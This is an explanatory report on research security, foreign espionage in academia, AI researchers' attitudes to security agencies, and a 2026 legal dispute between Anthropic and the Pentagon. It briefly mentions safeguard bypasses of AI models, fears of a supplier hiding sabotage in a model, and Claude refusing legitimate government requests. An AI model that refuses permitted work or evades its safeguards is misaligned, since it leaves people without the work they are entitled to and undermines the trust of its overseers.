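Some students and scholars have worked for foreign intelligence services. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology. After an officer of China's Ministry of State Security recruited him, Ji collected information on people he might approach, some of them engineers at defence contractors. He also joined the US Army Reserve. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and he received eight years in prison.

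His contact, Xu Yanjun, used academic life as cover. Xu and his colleagues invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, paid his expenses, and then began asking for the company's secrets about engine fan blades. By then the company and the FBI were watching. American agents lured Xu to Belgium, and in 2022 a court in Ohio sentenced him to 20 years. The invitation was a good approach because professors are routinely asked to lecture abroad.

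The FBI is at least as concerned about people who are not professional spies. It uses the term "non-traditional intelligence collectors" for researchers, students and others who gather sensitive information for a foreign entity, actively or passively, outside that entity's intelligence organisations. They are difficult to catch because, as FBI officials told the GAO, their activity may not break any law until the information reaches a foreign entity, when the harm has already occurred.

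A researcher may also have no good way to refuse a request for information. Since 2017, Chinese law has obliged organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A doctoral student with a state scholarship and parents in Wuhan might answer an official's questions about her laboratory without sharing the government's aims. A counterintelligence officer can therefore conclude very little from her personal honesty. The pressure on such students is a reason to protect them as well as to watch them.

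MI5's accusation against CGTRI raises a further danger that ordinary security would not address. If it is right, the Ministry of State Security got research by commissioning it from academics, without having to steal it. Most people would not recognise a paper on hiding data in images as help for a spy agency, and academics could publish it openly. Much of the useful knowledge in AI is similarly unclassified and lies in methods, code and trained people.

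The agencies' leaders generally accept that most foreign students are no threat, but it is hard to decide how to look for the exceptions. In a joint address with the FBI's director in 2022, the head of MI5 said that Britain had almost 150,000 Chinese students and that, in almost all cases, this was good for them and for the country.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute theft of trade secrets, hacking and economic espionage on behalf of China. The department never defined which cases belonged to the programme. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been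 convicted.

The conviction rate makes the programme look worse than it was, because the total includes cases still in progress and people in China whom no American court could try. The initiative also included the prosecution of Xu. The cases against academics are a fairer test, and their record was poor. Most of them concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding such ties from NASA. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 the department dropped its case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after arresting him. Its best-known successful case was against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent and had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment scheme.

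Counterintelligence officers would object to judging their work by the trials it produces. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that the best result is sometimes to trace a whole network to its source rather than to make an arrest. That reasoning applies to much secret work, but it cannot justify charging a professor when the evidence did not support the charge.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in the prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

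### Measuring the fear

Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues published the best-known evidence of the damage in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

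The survey's findings warrant some caution. Respondents chose to take part online, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Several of the researchers were active in the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative. The survey had no comparison group of other scientists, and the same people had not been surveyed earlier. Recent attacks on Asian Americans during the pandemic would also have made Xie's respondents feel unsafe. Considering leaving is also very different from leaving. When *Nature* polled its readers in March 2025, during deep cuts to American science, 75% of more than 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving.

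Xie and colleagues also used publication records to trace scientists' moves, and found that more scientists of Chinese origin left the United States for China after 2018. This is better evidence because it records what people did. But China was spending heavily to attract them at the time, so the initiative can account for only part of the increase.

A year later, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) published a stronger study of the investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. They followed the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when weighted by citations. The comparison controls for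 anything that affected all international science equally, which a survey can't do. The pandemic remains a problem because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did. The study also covers only biomedicine, and nobody seems to have done a similar one for AI.

The available evidence on how security policy affects AI talent is mixed. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, analysed papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A policy that drove the first group away would remove more talent than espionage could. But most have stayed. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International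 Peace. These figures don't measure how many younger people decided never to come.

In Britain, the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a study of how academics perceive and respond to research security. Its report found that tighter measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026).

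Critics of the counterintelligence case are right that broad investigations frightened loyal scientists and probably prevented some research. It is much less clear whether the investigations drove out many of the best people in AI. The two sides could agree on more than they do, since naming funders, listing institutions and training everyone cast far less suspicion on people because of their birthplace than the prosecutions did.

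American policy has been moving the other way. Seth's *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (2026) reported claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the Trump administration had stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists. They represent the people affected, so they give only one side, but the title shows that the end of the original programme had done little to reassure them.

### Joint papers, conferences and visas in AI

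In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American AI research with Chinese universities and companies. It did not pass. That September the House added a broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with institutions linked to China and other adversaries, including by co-writing a paper. Hundreds of academics objected, and Congress left the proposal out of the final law.

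A ban on joint papers with Chinese researchers would do little to keep secrets, since the results are published. The better argument for a ban is that co-authors share unpublished code and practical know-how before publication. But the knowledge passes both ways, and in AI the Chinese partner may now have as much to teach. Britain has tried to choose by subject. In November 2025 its government named four fields for scientific cooperation with China, including health and agriculture but not AI.

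Security concerns also affected conferences, where much AI research first appears. NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because many researchers could not get American visas. In March 2026 its organisers announced rules that would have kept out papers from institutions on a wide range of American sanctions lists, which include several leading Chinese technology companies. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. The organisers apologised within days, explaining that they had linked to a broader set of restrictions than the law required. No agency appears to have asked for the rules, which came from lawyers and volunteers who feared breaking the law.

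Visas are the one area where officials decide directly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He did not define the fields, but most definitions would include machine learning. The party has around 100 million members, so a student's connection to it could be a parent who is a schoolteacher and a member. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then in the country, so students considering a doctorate in AI that autumn had to weigh both statements.

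## Why AI researchers trust or distrust security agencies

A university researcher who finds a short piece of text that makes several popular chatbots ignore their safeguards will probably publish a paper online, under her own and her co-authors' names, and expect other laboratories to test the finding and point out any mistakes. A security official who found the same text would first ask who else might have it and what they could do with it. He would then tell the few people who could fix the problem, and perhaps nobody else.

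Security officials follow a rule called need to know, under which people see a secret only if their job requires it, whatever clearance they hold. The rule makes sense if a skilled adversary reads everything and may have recruited someone in the next office. For the same reason, officials tend to judge people by what they could do, since intentions are easy to fake and can change. Researchers usually assume that a critic also wants the right answer, but they expect to see evidence before they believe anyone.

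Open criticism catches honest mistakes, but it does nothing about a reader who wants to use a correct result to do harm, or a colleague whose parents are under pressure from a foreign government. Secrecy keeps results from such people, but it also hides officials' mistakes from people who could correct them. For example, the Seattle engineers who received a secrecy order for their voice scrambler in 1978 had no way to learn that people inside the NSA thought the order was pointless.

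AI researchers and security agencies are closer than this suggests on what should be published, the question that matters most to the agencies. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers what must be shared every time they publish. A general description of the methods was chosen by 84%, but only 22% chose the trained model, which is what a foreign spy would most want to steal. Most (59%) also wanted work that might do harm to be reviewed before publication, though by machine-learning institutions rather than the NSA.

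### Project Maven and the surveys that followed

A protest at Google did much to spread the idea that AI researchers refuse to work with the security services. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in images, and hired Google for 18 months. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

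Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, wanted to know whether the protesters were typical. In spring 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. Among those asked about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 4% responded, so the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't, and Aiken and colleagues call their results only a first step.

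They also ran a small experiment in which each person considered one of five invented contracts. Of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those offered a project on headsets to help American soldiers in battle. The two groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points. The most common objection to Pentagon work in general was discomfort with how the military would use it. Others disliked the paperwork, the need for a clearance and the limits on publishing.

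Aiken and colleagues also asked 67 people to rate individual agencies. The respondents liked the National Science Foundation and NIST best and the Department of Homeland Security least, and their view of the NSA was slightly unfavourable. CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026) is part of NIST, and CISA is part of Homeland Security, so the two civilian bodies that now approach AI developers may start with very different reputations. But the sample is tiny, and only about half the respondents rated NIST.

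Academic researchers were more hostile. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the survey questions. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), those doing research in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average. The American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to build lethal autonomous weapons.

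These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked an international group of researchers whom they trusted and what they opposed, while Aiken and colleagues asked American employees whether they would take a job. Someone can distrust the Pentagon and still want to work on its problems, and CSET's respondents chose "interesting problems" more often than any other benefit.

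The objectors also seem aware of foreign threats. ExecutiveGov (2022) describes a RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers, which ran from December 2020 to April 2021. At least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet more than three-quarters of respondents in all the groups surveyed, including those engineers, regarded China and Russia as serious threats. An agency that responds to reluctance with another briefing about China may therefore fail to address the reasons for it.

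*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of AI businesses, found that nearly 65% of participants were comfortable with the Pentagon using AI for lethal purposes and 11% were not. The difficulty and cost of government contracts deterred companies more than ethical concerns did. But firms that answer questions about Pentagon contracts are probably more interested in them than most firms are.

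None of these surveys asked how people would feel about a visit from a counterintelligence officer, and nobody seems to have published a survey of AI researchers since the government's dispute with Anthropic began in February 2026. The available evidence since then comes from people who chose to speak out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that two groups of workers, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged their own companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, later filed a court brief supporting it.

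Nearly half of 1,541 registered voters also sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in March, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). That does not amount to opposition to military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found no blanket rejection of it. People who thought AI risky were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

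### The dispute among AI safety researchers

People who work on AI safety have an extra reason to be careful, because their warnings might make officials want to build the systems they describe. Someone who tells a general that a future AI system could seize power hopes he will want to prevent it, but he may instead decide that his own country should build it first.

At a 2018 conference, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and Jade Leung, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, debated the danger of raising runaway AI with officials (transcribed as *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*). Baum thought the danger was small because officials had already heard of runaway AI, at least from newspapers, and mostly dismissed it as improbable or remote. He preferred to talk to them about systems that behave unpredictably and cause unintended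 harm, a concern that applied equally to the weapons and vehicles of the day.

Nuclear weapons were the best topic for Baum to open with, because specialists in them are used to worrying about very unlikely catastrophes and none of them wants an unpredictable machine in charge of a warhead. He gave the example of a new American stealth bomber that would be able to fly without a crew, but the military expected to keep a person on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong.

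Leung saw very little useful engagement at the time and much potential for harm. She thought that the agencies were more competent than people in her field assumed, so they could act on what they learned. She also knew of many cases in which officials had responded to information by seeking military advantage, and none in which they had taken in a warning about long-term risk. Baum replied that officials varied widely and that researchers should get to know them individually. Leung agreed that relationships take time and might be needed one day, but doubted that anyone could choose the right listener and rely on the message reaching a decision-maker intact. She later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body that works with the security services.

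Later writers have taken both positions. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on a forum for the same community, argues that outsiders mostly meet the less effective parts of an agency, where staff turnover is high, and wrongly conclude that the whole agency is harmless. The post also speculates that officials might target people who campaign against dangerous research, but gives no examples. One reader replied that people who share the community's values should take jobs in national security.

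Others have disagreed about whether treating AI as a security matter speeds up a race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a secure lead over China, partly so that it could slow down when safety required it. His argument works only if the leader does slow down and the rival doesn't respond to the lead by speeding up.

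AI researchers have tended to pay little attention to competition between the United States and China. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage each of 13 problems over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of this competition received the researchers' lowest rating, 1.77, compared with 2.52 from the American public. The researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments would manage it well.

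The events of 2026 give each side of the 2018 debate some support. In his June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is the attitude Leung expected. He also ordered agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, steerable and controllable. This is close to the message Baum had been taking to Washington, though rivalry with China would have shaped policy without help from safety researchers. Baum probably did not expect the next argument, which was over whether the government or the developer should control the AI.

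### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Anthropic dealt with the American government in several capacities in 2026:

| Date | What the government did | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 4 March | Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk | Customer imposing a penalty |
| April | White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it | Customer and evaluator |
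| 5 June | Trump offered willing AI companies help against theft | Adviser |
| 12 to 30 June | The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Regulator |
| 8 September | The NSA, FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models, including Anthropic's | Adviser |

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began with a contract. Judge Rita Lin recounts the mostly undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence,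 but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

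The government's strongest argument was that military decisions belong to elected officials. The president commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes some of that power away from people voters can remove. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto.

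Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, added practical reasons in a memorandum and later statements to the court. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. That would work poorly during an attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a contractor. He argued that AI models are hard to inspect and that a hostile supplier might hide something in one or disable it during a war.

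Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law did not resolve this concern, because such surveillance might be legal. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and he told officials, before they acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned.

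Anthropic had good evidence against the fear of sabotage. Once a copy of Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what people ask it. Updating it means replacing it entirely with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The two limits were only written terms, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Both sides had a reasonable position in the contract dispute over drones and surveillance, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But officials went much further. In his post on 27 February, Hegseth forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Trump's order also affected agencies that had no part in the dispute, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic had sought the government's advice on nuclear secrets,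 and the NNSA had helped it build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons. After the order, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

Officials' conduct also undermined the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence.

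### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a 2010 law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government's written reasons came to four pages. By then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and relied instead on the government's lack of trust in the company.

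On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build in refusals the military did not want. Security officials usually reason this way, from capability rather than intention, and the judges read a 2018 law as allowing it.

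The judges' technical argument has some merit, because a developer decides how a model behaves before delivering it and so can influence it without remote access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court pointed to requests that Claude had refused. One refusal in 2025 affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. Such refusals can interfere with legitimate government work even when nobody intends harm.

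But the argument applies to every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Government testers at the British institute and CAISI even helped OpenAI and Anthropic do this by attacking their safeguards and reporting the gaps. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. Developers now have to consider whether a safeguard that one agency praises could count against them at another.

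The designation remains in force, so military contractors still cannot use Claude on work that it covers, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its supporters include former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, so the dispute is not simply between researchers and security agencies (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

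### June's memorandum and export order

Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11. Its termination clause, which enforces the rule against suppliers switching off or altering military AI, also covers subcontractors. Governments can usually end a contract when it suits them, so the clause's main change is to require officials to do so where the law allows.

In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House said that earlier policy had made the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers, and that eight leading AI companies had agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Having several suppliers is a sensible precaution. It also weakens the case for punishing any one of them, since a refusal matters less when seven others are available.

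Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump's national security AI memorandum settles who controls a system once the government has it, but not who decides what it may lawfully do. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz, lists the laboratory, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates. Trump repeated that agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that he created no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce this, unlike for the rules on buying AI.

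A week later, the Commerce Department issued the export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after someone found a way round their safeguards. The government had reason for alarm, because officials had seen an earlier Mythos find weaknesses in classified networks within hours, and Anthropic had called that model too dangerous for general release. If people could get round the safeguards, foreign intelligence services might obtain the same abilities through an ordinary account. Trump had just ruled out licences for new models, so export law was one of the few powers the government could use to stop the two models quickly.

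Anthropic considered the weakness narrow, and security specialists protested that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. According to Defense One, the order also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that the order continued the Pentagon's campaign, since a planned punishment would presumably have spared the NSA. It suggests instead that one part of the government did not know, or did not much care, what another part needed.

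The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Two months later the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to all the models. Defense One notes that "access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to running a copy on the government's own machines. The difference matters a great deal to developers, because they can cut off a customer of their service but cannot recall a copy. Kosiba also said that people at the NSA would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Researchers who share Amodei's worry about lawful surveillance will find that assurance as incomplete as the Pentagon's promise.

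### Proposals for building trust

OpenAI and some members of Congress want a civilian agency to test models, which would keep testing separate from intelligence agencies. A stricter version would separate advice from enforcement, so that no office could both help a company and punish it. The events of 2026 suggest that reorganizing agencies would achieve little. The NNSA had no dispute with Anthropic but stopped working with it because the president told every agency to, and CAISI's place in the Commerce Department did not protect Anthropic from the department's export officials.

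A law restricting what officials may do with information would be a stronger protection. American aviation has a working example. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976 and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to report weaknesses in their own models. It would not have helped Anthropic in February, because officials acted on a contract dispute and the company's public statements, not on anything it had told them in confidence.

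Publishing the government's terms would also give companies only limited protection. Hegseth published his in January, when he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so Anthropic knew exactly what he wanted. The law he used against the company also had published safeguards, including a duty to consider milder measures first, but Lin found no sign that he had considered any. Published rules protect a company only if a court can enforce them in time, and Lin took six months to reach a final ruling.

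There is a little evidence on how published principles affect individuals. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the CSET survey, and two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After seeing a link to the principles, more than half of 72 respondents said the principles made no difference to their willingness to do Pentagon work. Nearly all the others said they were now more willing.

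Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the rules for autonomous weapons. That would address the strongest argument on each side, because elected legislators would decide and a company could rely on limits that a new defence secretary couldn't cancel. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, doubts that the present White House would feel bound by those limits. He thinks a system that relies on human accountability works only if the people running it respect the other branches of government.

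The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, presents itself as a neutral intermediary. It plans to collect findings from several AI companies, remove the names, and explain the results to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. It overstates the problem when it argues that competition law prevents the companies from sharing such findings directly, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some.

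Anonymity would be hard to maintain because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an official who reads that one of them has an unusually good hacking model can probably guess which. Neutrality is also difficult because the institute is developing its tests for the Pentagon with Scale AI, in which Meta, itself an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in 2025. An intermediary could still be useful for findings that several companies share, where nobody needs to know which company reported them first.

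Working together may build more trust than any of these arrangements. Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked on Pentagon projects viewed them more favourably, although people who already liked the Pentagon were also more likely to have taken such work. Small Wars Journal reported in June that, under an arrangement with the NSA, Anthropic engineers with security clearances worked alongside the agency's staff to test and protect models. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then removing Anthropic's products from its other systems.
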